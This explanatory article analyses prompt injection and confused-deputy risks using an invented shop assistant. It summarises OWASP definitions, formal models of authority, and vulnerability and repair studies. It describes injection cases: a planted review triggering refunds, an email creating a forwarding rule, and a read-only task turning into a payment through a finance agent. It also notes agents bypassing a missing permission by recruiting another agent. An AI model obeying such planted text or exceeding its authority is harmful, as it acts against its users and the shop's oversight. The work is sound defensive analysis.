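# How control of a language model's output gives indirect access to an application's privileges

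## How a model's output comes to trigger actions

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its output has effects outside the conversation only because developers connect it to other software, such as a browser that displays the reply, a database that answers a query, a command shell, or a payment service. A downstream component is any program that receives the output and uses it. A sink is the function inside that component where the text takes effect, such as the one that runs a query.

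An application usually holds more privileges (permissions to perform operations on a resource) than the people who use it. For example, a shop's server can read every order in the database, which a customer cannot do. But if the server acts on a model's output and a customer can influence that output, the customer has some indirect access to the server's privileges.

The invented example used throughout is an online shop with a support assistant built on a language model. A customer who has placed 3 orders opens the chat window. The assistant's software connects to the order database through an account that can read all 40,000 orders, and it holds a payment-service key that can issue refunds. The customer may see only their own 3 orders and may request a refund but not grant one. This arrangement is fairly ordinary. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a tutorial from a company that makes security-testing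 tools, describes a support model with interfaces for managing users, orders and stock. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, lists account lookups and refunds for lost orders among the functions a developer might connect.

### The path of one request

Suppose the customer types, "Where is order 20417, and can I still return it?" The shop's software sends the model this question, preceded by the developer's instructions ("help customers with their own orders, follow the returns policy") and descriptions of the available functions. It may also retrieve and add documents that seem relevant, such as the returns policy, the product page and a few customer reviews.

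The model then produces output, which may be a reply or a tool call. A tool call is structured output that names a function and its argument values, in this case an order-lookup function and the number 20417. Nothing has happened to the database yet. Aalto University's course text *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* stresses that the call is only a request. The application's ordinary code has to parse the request, validate it and decide whether to run the function.

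If the code runs the call, the database executes a query under the application's account. The database can identify that account but not the customer who is typing. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model produces either another tool call or a final answer. In OpenAI's version of this loop, the application can repeat these steps as many times as the task needs. PortSwigger points out that the user may not know these calls are happening.

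The final answer goes to the customer's browser, which is also a downstream component. If the web page inserts the answer as raw HTML, any script in it will run. The effect of a model's output depends heavily on how the application passes it to the component that acts on it. The security blog Embrace the Red gives the example of yolo, a tool that turns requests into shell commands but by default leaves the user to review and run them. If the tool sent those commands straight to the shell, they would run immediately.

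The shop can put all the protection that ordinary code offers between the parsing and the effect. A format check there is useful but does little for privacy, since another customer's order number would pass it just as 20417 does. Better protection comes from a recommendation that OpenAI's guide makes for getting function calls to work well, which is not to make the model fill in values the application already has. If the order is already known from an earlier menu, the code should supply its number, and the refund function should not take one from the model. A shop that neither follows this advice nor checks who owns the order gives its customer a way to read 40,000 orders. Of those, 39,997 are excess access, meaning indirect access that a person has no permission to use directly.

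### Instructions and data in one sequence

Chat software displays a conversation as separate messages, each labeled with who wrote it. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that software converts these messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Special control tokens in the same sequence often mark where each speaker's turn begins. Models tend to give some speakers' roles more weight than others only because developers train them to.

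Careless websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type a command of their own, an attack called SQL injection. Parameterized queries fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's values in a way that stops the database engine from ever interpreting a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that no such fix exists for current language models, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings help but are not a hard security boundary.

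*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how much role labels affect a model's internal processing of text. The researchers wrapped identical web text in each of five role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognize the label from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening, where style affected the scores far more than the labels did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text. Those percentages come from one conversation in one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but user-style text labelled as tool output gave a similar result in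 several models.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that the problem is unavoidable. Their starting point is that a model turns every token into a vector using the same function, whoever wrote the token. They then ask how well the best possible classifier could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the resulting representations. If both are equally likely, its lowest achievable error is

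½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations have identical distributions and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. Perfect separation therefore requires zero overlap. At the input layer overlap is certain, because "refund" has the same vector in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's review. The proof goes on to say that untrusted text enters the computation that produces tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behavior over infinitely many ways of encoding a message.

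The theorem is narrower than it sounds. Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove the overlap in the deeper layers, where context has already changed the vectors. The property they show to be unattainable is that decisions such as tool authorization stay the same when untrusted text changes its encoding but not its meaning. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, in every encoding, would have this property. The proof also rules out only perfect consistency and gives no failure rate. The theorem's most practical part may be its list of systems outside its scope. The list includes any system in which a mechanism outside the model decides on tool calls, as the shop's server code could.

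What should a developer assume about the output, then? If any part of the input may have shaped it, the cautious answer is that the output is no more trustworthy than the least trusted part. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) states the principle for combined information, which counts as trusted only if every source is trusted. *SPA* (2026) applies the same rule to each step of an agent's plan. When sources can be ranked on a single scale, the rule is just a minimum:

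trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n)).

Once the shop's assistant has read a product review, the server should treat the assistant's next tool call as if the reviewer might have written it.

This rule assumes the worst case, so it also restricts harmless answers, and most answers produced with a stranger's review in the input will be harmless. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the rule as sound but possibly too conservative, and points to work that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that labels accumulate as data from many sources mixes, until every item carries every label and the labels are useless. David C relays a blunter practical version from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from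 some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

### Where harmful output comes from

Trouble in the shop can begin with the customer, with someone who never opens the chat, or with nobody at all.

Steering a model means causing it to emit output chosen by someone other than its designer. When users do this with text they type themselves, it is called direct prompt injection. For example, the customer might claim to work for the shop and ask about a neighbor's order. Because the person steering the model is also the one logged in, the server at least has a record of whose permissions should apply.

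An attacker can also steer the model by planting text in something it reads. A seller could put a sentence in a product description, and the assistant would read it while helping an innocent customer. This is indirect prompt injection, which Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described early on in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing. They argued that an application which retrieves documents blurs the line between data and instructions, so a retrieved text can control whether and how the application calls other services. Someone can plant such text on a public web page, send it by email, hide it in a code repository, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. PortSwigger gives the example of an email that asks for all the recipient's mail to be forwarded to another person. When the user requests a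 summary, the model responds with a call that creates a forwarding rule. OWASP (2023), in version 1.1 of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, describes a model in this position as a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Greshake and colleagues gave good evidence that the attack was feasible but little evidence of how often it would work. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built around GPT-4, with tools for search, email and memory. The tools in these applications returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. The demonstrations were individual examples. In code completion, the planted text was much less effective inside larger programs. Bing Chat blocked certain prompts when a user typed them but let them through when they arrived in a web page, which is relevant to any application that screens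 only what users type.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection in the input from its success, which requires the model to follow the planted instruction instead of the user's task. Even then, the attack can harm the shop's accounts only if the application runs the resulting call and the payment service accepts it.

A model can also trigger the wrong action by mistake. For example, the assistant might swap two digits in an order number and refund a stranger's purchase. A filter that looks for attacks would miss this because there was no attack, but a check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer would stop the refund whatever the cause.

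### OWASP's definitions

The comparison between controlling a model's output and having access to an application's functions dates back at least to the summer of 2023, when the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, was drafting a list for applications built on language models. In version 0.5, with an entry dated July 1, OWASP (2023) described "insecure output handling", in which an application blindly accepts a model's output and passes it directly to backend, privileged or browser-side functions. OWASP wrote that because prompt input can control that output, the behavior is "akin to providing users indirect access to additional functionality."

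The draft classed this flaw as a type of prompt injection. By version 1.1, in October, OWASP had dropped that classification and defined the flaw as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. The change is an improvement because it separates prompt injection, which is a way to get the model to write something, from the application's handling of that output, which the developer controls. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* renamed the entry, kept the comparison almost word for word and added examples involving database queries, file paths and email templates.

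"Users" is too narrow a word for who gains access, because someone who writes a web page can also steer the model. OWASP's 2023 text partly covers this by listing exposure to indirect injection among the conditions that make the flaw worse. It also lists granting the model privileges beyond those intended for end users, which is exactly the shop's situation.

OWASP has a separate entry for excessive agency, which covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous output, whatever made the model malfunction. OWASP traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and a careless shop could manage all of them. It might leave the refund function connected to an assistant meant only to answer questions, let that assistant read 40,000 orders on behalf of a customer with 3, and pay out refunds with no human approval. (In OWASP's 2026 ranking, according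 to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, excessive agency stands third and improper output handling last.)

The two flaws need different fixes. When a reply carries a script into the customer's browser, the flaw is improper output handling, even if the assistant has no tools, and encoding the reply before display fixes it. A valid request to refund somebody else's order contains nothing to encode, so the fix is to limit what the assistant has permission to do. The two flaws can overlap, however. In one of OWASP's scenarios for output handling, a chat feature writes database queries and deletes every table when a user asks. Checking the query would prevent that, but so would using a database account without permission to delete.

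Overreliance, the third entry in this group, concerns people who trust wrong answers. If the assistant tells a customer they have 60 days to return an item when the policy allows 30, and the customer sends the parcel late, the harm occurs because the customer believed the answer, and no software acted on it. If the shop's server had also copied "60 days" into the order record without checking it, that would be improper output handling.

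## The theory of how permissions pass to whoever steers the model

In the late 1970s, a user of Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, destroyed the company's billing records by telling a compiler where to save debugging output. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts the incident with inessential details changed, and its title became the name for this kind of failure.

Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a SYSX file, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing file. One user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because it checked only the compiler's permissions.

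The compiler treated the file name as a file name, and no program mistook data for a command. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It carried authority from the person running it and authority from Tymshare, and it had no way to tell the operating system which of the two a given write relied on. Checking the name would not have helped much, because people had good reasons to send output to other directories and SYSX held other sensitive files. Hardy also pointed out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the extra permission. The same could happen in a shop, where an assistant that answers questions about the returns policy can do little damage until a developer connects the refund key, even if nobody changes its instructions.

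Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so someone without a capability for the billing file could not choose it as the output.

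### The formal condition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the problem to four conditions. A confused deputy occurs when, for some operation on some resource,

1. the user has no permission to perform it,
2. the deputy has that permission,
3. the user sends the deputy a request, and
4. the deputy performs the operation as a consequence of the request.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) states nearly the same condition for agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several tool calls. In its example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to fetch the figures.

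Read literally, the four conditions also cover ordinary services. A shopper cannot move money between banks, but a payment gateway does so at the shopper's request. Gallo excludes such cases by asking whether the requester had the right to cause the effect by any means. The shopper had the right to cause the payment, but the Tymshare user had no right to cause a write to the billing file. The user's rights did not matter when the compiler updated its own statistics, because the user had not chosen that file.

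Gallo also proves a trade-off. A system cannot rule out confused deputies if its programs may hold permissions beyond the requester's, as the shop's server does, and its checks depend only on whether the program holds the permission, not on which request led to its use. Suppose the owner of order 20417 asks the shop about it, and later a stranger does. The database receives the same query from the same account both times, so a check based only on the query and the account must either refuse the owner or serve the stranger.

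The theorem is nearly obvious when stated this way, but it explains why stronger credentials for the application don't solve the problem. A token that works only with the server's secret key proves that the shop's server is making the call, but the server also makes the call when an attacker is steering the model.

### Calculating excess access

The four conditions identify a confused deputy without measuring how much it exposes. The following calculation, which is this reference's own, gives a rough measure. Take a person p and list every output that p can get the model to produce. Next to each output, write the effects that the application would cause on receiving it. The union of those effects is p's indirect access:

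indirect(p) = effects(output 1) ∪ effects(output 2) ∪ …

Then remove everything that p has the right to cause without the model, for instance through the shop's ordinary account page:

excess(p) = indirect(p) − permitted(p).

In the unprotected shop, the assistant can look up any of 40,000 orders and refund each of them once, which makes 80,000 possible effects. The customer has a right to only 3 of these, the lookups of their own orders. The other 79,997 are excess access. They consist of the 39,997 lookups counted earlier and all 40,000 refunds, because customers cannot grant refunds even on their own orders.

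The list is deliberately pessimistic in including outputs that are hard to elicit, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a forbidden call, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. David C recommends that designers assume the same worst case, in which an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

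The count ignores severity, so viewing an order counts as much as issuing a refund. It also has to treat a series of calls as one output, because harmless calls can add up to a harmful result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data and infers relationships that no single source reveals.

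A developer can reduce excess access at four points in the calculation. In the table's hypothetical case, 2,500 of the 40,000 orders are recent enough to return.

| Remedy | Version in the shop | Excess lookups | Excess refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make fewer outputs elicitable | Training stops the model from ever producing a refund call | 39,997 | 0 |
| Accept fewer outputs downstream | The server rejects refunds on orders too old to return | 39,997 | 2,500 |
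| Give the application fewer permissions | The shop removes the refund key | 39,997 | 0 |
| Bind each action to the requester's permissions | The server runs a call only if this customer could cause the same effect without the model | 0 | 0 |

Training brings the count to zero only if no wording ever produces a refund call. If training only makes such calls rare, the count stays the same. The other remedies are ordinary code and work whatever the model outputs. Removing the key is certain to prevent all refunds through the assistant, including those to people who are entitled to them.

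Binding reaches zero by definition, because it limits the effects to those in permitted(p), and the subtraction removes all of those. It is a form of per-call authorization, a check outside the model on each call and its argument values. The check has to take the customer's identity from the login session, because in the conversation a customer can claim to be someone else.

### Acting with the victim's rights

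Suppose the shop adopts binding and also replaces its refund function with one that any customer may use to file a refund request for staff to decide. A stranger writes a product review containing an instruction to request refunds on all the reader's orders. The assistant reads the review while helping a customer who has three orders, and it produces a call for each one. The server confirms that each order belongs to the logged-in customer and that customers may request refunds, so it accepts all three calls.

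The customer's own excess access is still zero. The reviewer's is not, because the reviewer has no rights over those orders and can now cause anything that the assistant's functions allow the customer to cause:

excess(reviewer) = permitted(customer) − permitted(reviewer).

That comes to 3 lookups and 3 refund requests. The lookups are useless to the reviewer unless the assistant can also send the results out. The stakes are small in a shop, but the same subtraction leaves far more for a stranger whose email reaches a system administrator's assistant.

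Hardy mentioned this problem in a parenthesis, calling it the companion to the confused deputy problem. A program runs with the authority of whoever invokes it, and a Trojan horse, a program that secretly works for its author, exploits that authority. The natural fix for the compiler is to make it use the invoker's authority, but that is the same authority a Trojan horse exploits. Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions therefore protects the shop from its customers but leaves each customer exposed to whatever the assistant reads.

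Siu and colleagues define confused deputy attacks and indirect prompt injection separately. For a confused deputy, they compare the user's permissions with the agent's. For indirect prompt injection, they require an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task. By this definition, a customer's email that orders the agent to send out all customer data is an injection, but a recipe page that gives an oven temperature is not, because the user asked for the recipe.

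One response is Willison and Bista's rule that the model's privileges drop to those of anyone whose text it reads. After reading a review, the assistant could do only what both the customer and the reviewer may do, so it could no longer look up the customer's order. This is safe, but the assistant couldn't help a customer who wants to know whether the kettle they ordered is the one reviewers complain about. Information-flow tracking, which labels data by origin and follows it through the system, is meant to be more selective.

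Another response is to limit the assistant to the current task. In Gallo's model, each request starts with only those of the user's privileges that the user has selected for it. "Where is order 20417?" might carry permission to read one order, so the assistant would lack permission to act on a planted refund request, even though the customer could have filed one. A task limit should only narrow the user's rights. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, warns that a customer service agent must not let a user's intent determine their permissions, or people will use the agent as a proxy.

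### Three principles from 1975

The remedies follow older advice. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprinted the original page for a university security course. Three of the eight principles apply directly to the shop.

**Least privilege** means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone investigates the misuse of a privilege. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents at several levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, which argument values are acceptable, how much data comes back, and what a second agent receives when the first delegates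 to it. For example, a shop that removes the refund function but lets the order lookup accept any order number has restricted the model's tools but not their arguments.

Agents make "the job" harder to define than it was in 1975. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from internal records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, and only the second plan needs permission to disclose them. The smallest sufficient set of privileges therefore depends on which plan the model picks.

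**Complete mediation** means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder note that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which the shop's database lacks when every query arrives from one account. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Zhou and Zhang give a modern example in which an agent prepares a message and somebody withdraws approval while the message is still in the queue.

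Under **fail-safe defaults**, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes developers' mistakes easier to notice, because a user soon complains if something legitimate is blocked, whereas the system works normally and nobody notices if a developer forgets to forbid something dangerous. David C similarly criticizes filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. A short list of calls that the server will run avoids this problem.

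### A read-only task that ends in a payment

Limits on a task can also be lost when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains planted text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the task was read-only. The finance agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service, which cannot detect that text in an email prompted the request, confirms that the credential is genuine and makes the payment.

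Binding the payment to the user's permissions would stop it if the user had no right to pay invoices, but not if the user were an accountant who pays them every day. In that case, only the limit on the task prohibited the payment, and that limit was lost at the handoff.

Gallo's model has a rule for this. Let C₀ be the set of privileges that the original request carries, and C₁, C₂ and so on the sets at each later step. No step may add anything:

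Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₂ ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀.

If C₀ contains only permission to read the inbox, no later step can gain permission to pay, however many agents the task passes through. Macaroons, a kind of access token, are one way to enforce this. Anyone holding a macaroon can add restrictions to it, such as an expiry time or a named recipient, but cannot remove any. The first agent would pass on a token valid only for reading the inbox, and the payment service would reject it.

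This works only if the payment service requires that token. The finance agent in the example has a valid payment credential, and if the service accepts that credential alone, the macaroon's restrictions are never checked. This is Gallo's trade-off again, with a second agent in place of the shop's server.

Tracing authority back to a person is also not enough. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, requires that every step's authority be traceable to a human grant. The accountant's payment could meet that requirement if it were traced to the accountant's general authority to pay. The study treats authority that isn't narrowed enough as a separate threat, and the invoice case suggests that this is right.

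This problem can also arise without planted text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it for help. Language models tend to comply because their training does not generally teach them to question the authority of whoever sends the prompt. In a variant, the first agent launches a new agent with the missing permission. Narrowing authority at each step would block both routes, but planted text could still corrupt work the agent is allowed to do, for example by getting it to leave one invoice out of the summary.

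### Is this different from SQL injection?

David C proposes calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of using the comparison with SQL injection. On this view, a model cannot be repaired the way a classical confused deputy can, so developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If the remaining risk is still intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool.

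Suppose the shop's assistant looks up orders with a parameterized query, and a customer persuades it to look up a neighbor's order, number 20418. Parameterization prevents SQL injection by making the database treat the number purely as a value. It does not restrict who can see an order, so the database returns the neighbor's. If the lookup also checks that the order belongs to the customer, it returns nothing, however thoroughly the customer has confused the model.

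Whether untrusted text can choose an action is a separate problem from whose authority the action uses. Parameterized queries solve the first problem for databases, and David C is right that nothing comparable solves it inside current models. But Tymshare lost its billing records because of the second problem, which ordinary code can still solve. The claim that the risk cannot be mitigated is therefore too strong when the customer types the text, because an ownership check entirely removes the customer's excess access. The claim is much more convincing when an attacker plants the text, because the action is then within the victim's rights and the only thing wrong with it is that the attacker chose it.

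A capability would not solve the problem in that case either. The shop could give the assistant three unforgeable references, one for each of the customer's orders, so that the model could not refer to any other order. But a planted instruction could still make it request a refund for the wrong one of the three.

How far the comparison with SQL holds also depends on how much of the query the developer lets the model write. If the model only supplies a number to a fixed query, the database still separates commands from values, but if it writes the whole query, the command itself is untrusted. David C's main recommendation, to constrain what the system can do with safeguards outside the model, applies in both cases.

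### What the definitions leave unsettled

Limiting an agent to its task requires somebody to say what the task permits, which people rarely do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who says "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the user's identity documents. Zhou and Zhang add that the agent may discover which permissions it needs only after it has started, so even a careful user could not list them all in advance.

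Asking users to write rules has not worked especially well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three groups of participants. One approved each action, one relied on a model to review actions, and one wrote reusable rules beforehand. The rules let through more actions outside the assigned task than either alternative. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups, so the looser protection added little usefulness.

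If a model turns the request into a policy instead, the problem can become circular. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may lead such a system to grant a broader scope than the user intended. *Intent Contracts* (2026) proposes a check on the planning model, which must state its goal and scope and quote the user word for word. A second, trusted model then decides what the user authorized and writes the tool call. A genuine quotation proves what the user said, but a model must still judge whether those words authorize the step. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same gap. Its design never grants more than the fixed permissions allow, but it keeps a call within the user's current request only if the system has interpreted that request correctly.

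Causation is the other unresolved problem. Gallo's fourth condition says that the deputy acts "as a consequence of" the request. In Hardy's compiler, the file name could be traced from the user to the operating system, but in a language model, all the text in the input may have contributed to a call. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions, and they describe building one as an open problem. Gallo concedes that a manipulated program could present an action caused by a request as one it started itself, with a fresh set of privileges. In a follow-up, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), Gallo accepts that preventing this requires complete mediation and a reliable way to attribute causes.

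Siu and colleagues' formula for a secure action depends heavily on judging intent. The action must serve the user's objective, and either every instruction behind it must come from an authenticated source or the action must serve the user's objective. The second requirement adds nothing, since any action that meets the first also meets the second. This causes a problem in their own example, where a user asks an agent to order ingredients and the recipe page contains text telling the agent to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but they also accept that the purchase serves the user's task. The requirement about sources therefore lets the payment through, and only a separate rule about where data may flow could still stop it.

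## Vulnerability databases, incident counts and expert votes

Vulnerability databases are public catalogs of security flaws in specific software. They cover many of the libraries a developer would use to build an assistant like the shop's, so they can show whether anyone has found this kind of confused deputy in real software.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, searched three databases for flaws in 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They had 2,888 flaws after removing duplicates. Five security researchers traced how an attack on each flaw would work, labeled every flaw independently, and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

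The researchers found 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only if a language model takes part in the attack. They left out doubtful cases, so this is a conservative count. Another 75 flaws were in software for language models but could be exploited without the model. The other 2,772 were unrelated to language models, partly because Huntr's list also covers general deep learning frameworks.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, had a serious flaw that let a maliciously crafted model file run an attacker's code while an application was loading it. The flaw is not one of the 41 because the attack succeeds before the model has produced any output.

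### Five ways output takes effect

Ma and colleagues sorted the 41 flaws into five kinds by what the application does with the model's output. A carelessly built version of the shop could have all five.

In 20 of the flaws, the application runs code or evaluates an expression that the model wrote. The shop would be exposed if it had the model write a formula for each partial refund and then evaluated the formula as Python. Langroid, a framework for building agents, had a flaw like this. One of its chat agents passed an expression from the model to an evaluation function in pandas, a data-analysis library, so anyone who could steer the model might have been able to run commands on the host computer. A shop that needs only arithmetic can avoid the problem by using an evaluator that supports only arithmetic.

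Seven flaws involve database queries written by the model. LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, ran such queries directly in SQLite, a small database engine. SQLite's command for attaching a second database file creates the file if it does not exist, so an attacker could use the model to create files on the server. The developers fixed this with SQLite's authorizer, which lets an application approve or refuse each action in a query. They set it to block attaching files but still allow legitimate reads.

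Another seven involve tool actions, which are tool calls that perform privileged operations, like the shop's order lookups and refunds. Ma and colleagues cite as an example a flaw in mcp-markdownify-server, which gives models tools for converting documents to Markdown.

Four flaws arise when the application displays the output. In one, ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chat models, showed HTML from the model in a chat component with sanitization (removal of dangerous markup) switched off, so a script in a saved message could run in the browser of anyone who viewed it. The fix restored sanitization at the last step before display.

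In the remaining three, the vulnerable code parses the output or passes it on to other functions. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, had a flaw in its parser for tool calls from the model Qwen3-Coder that let attackers run code remotely. Per-call authorization does not help if the parser runs first. Even if the shop's server would refuse every improper refund, an attacker could take it over while it was still parsing the model's request.

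The counts depend on what people looked for and published as well as on what exists. Bounty hunters have good reason to look for ways to run code, because these are among the most damaging flaws. The sample also covers only open-source components. If the shop's developers forgot an ownership check in their own private code, they would probably fix it without telling anyone, so the flaw would not be counted. Tool actions may therefore account for a much larger share of the flaws in deployed applications than the 7 of 41 in this sample.

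### What makes these flaws severe

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical, the highest band on the standard severity scale. Ma and colleagues report that this share is larger than for other flaws in language-model software and for conventional software flaws. However, they give the differences as 15.5% and 30.3% in the abstract, and as 28.8% and 35.1% in the body of the paper. The direction is the same in both places, but neither pair of figures is safe to quote.

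It is also unclear how much the model contributes to the difference. Weaknesses that let an attacker inject or execute commands make up 65.9% of the 41 flaws, while the comparison groups contain many more problems such as access to the wrong files or exhausted resources. A flaw that lets an attacker run code on a server is usually critical, whether the code came from a model or a web form. Isolating the model's contribution would require comparing code-execution flaws that need a model with those that do not.

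A severity rating also describes a flaw in general, but the damage it does in a particular application depends on that application's permissions. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that limiting a fooled agent to a single record reduces a breach to a log entry. The LlamaIndex flaw would do little harm in an application whose account could not create files.

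### Repairing the flaws automatically

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding tools could repair the flaws. They tried all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A repair counted as successful only if the software still built, every security test failed to exploit it, and every test of its normal functions passed. The security tests used prepared malicious output instead of calling a live model, so they measured whether the downstream code could withstand bad output, not how likely a model was to produce it.

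On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model and 36.6% of the other flaws in language-model software. The table breaks down the 25.8% figure, with the attempts of all 20 combinations pooled.

| How output takes effect | Flaws | Published example | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 20 | Langroid | 34% |
| Generated queries | 7 | LlamaIndex | 12% |
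| Tool actions | 7 | mcp-markdownify-server | 10% |
| Rendering | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT | 8% |
| Parsing or dispatch | 3 | vLLM | 55% |

Flaws in generated code may be easier to repair because the dangerous function is often explicit and in one place. A repair for tool actions has to block harmful calls while allowing useful ones, and the code may not specify which are harmful. The percentages for the smaller categories are based on very few flaws, though many combinations tried to repair each one.

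The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but didn't stop every version of the attack. Such patches made up 27% to 44% of failed attempts, depending on the repair tool. In ChuanhuChatGPT, one patch neutralized HTML in the normal path for processing messages. It stopped three versions of the attack, but messages that already had a certain wrapper skipped that path and reached the browser unchanged. The developers put their fix in the final display step, which worked because every message passes through it.

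The LlamaIndex attempt failed in the opposite way. The repair tool searched the model's query for dangerous keywords, which also blocked harmless queries that used a word like "attach" as a name. SQLite's authorizer avoids this mistake because it checks what a query would do rather than its wording. Both cases are reasons to put the check at the sink, where the application can inspect the actual effect.

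The experiment gives weaker support for the claim that a model's involvement makes a flaw harder to repair. Without controls, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for flaws that need a model as for the others. After controlling for the tool and model, programming language, severity and year, the ratio was 0.78, where 1 would mean no difference. The correct patches for flaws that need a model were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for the others. The strongest combination of tool and model repaired nearly the same share of both groups, 22 of 41 flaws that need a model (54%) and 42 of 75 others (56%). Newer models than the four tested are now available, so the success rates are probably out of date.

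### Counting every flaw in AI software

Other studies count flaws of every kind in AI-related software and get much larger totals. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 529 flaws in 77 projects from databases, bounty reports and security companies. They classed 431 as traditional problems, such as faulty access control, and 98 as specific to language models. The largest group of the 98 involved mishandled resources such as model files. Only 24, or 4.5% of all 529 flaws, came from failing to validate a model's output.

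The share falls further in wider collections. The 41 flaws make up 1.4% of Ma and colleagues' 2,888. They also report that only 11 of the 1,229 flaws (0.9%) in LLMSCBench, an earlier collection, needed a model for the attack. These percentages depend mostly on how much ordinary software each study included, so they are a poor measure of the risk to an application that passes a model's output to a database.

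Wang and colleagues also examined 63,243 publicly reachable language-model services and found that 45.6% had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. Three popular projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for over 90% of the affected services. A scan like this shows how many installations are affected, whereas a vulnerability database lists each flaw only once. But the 45.6% is not an estimate of how many services let a model's output misuse their permissions, because most of the known flaws in these projects are traditional ones, and a vulnerable service has not necessarily been attacked.

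### OWASP's 2026 ranking

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of ten risks for language-model applications. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment, and this was the first to use incident data as well. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to assign them to a risk.

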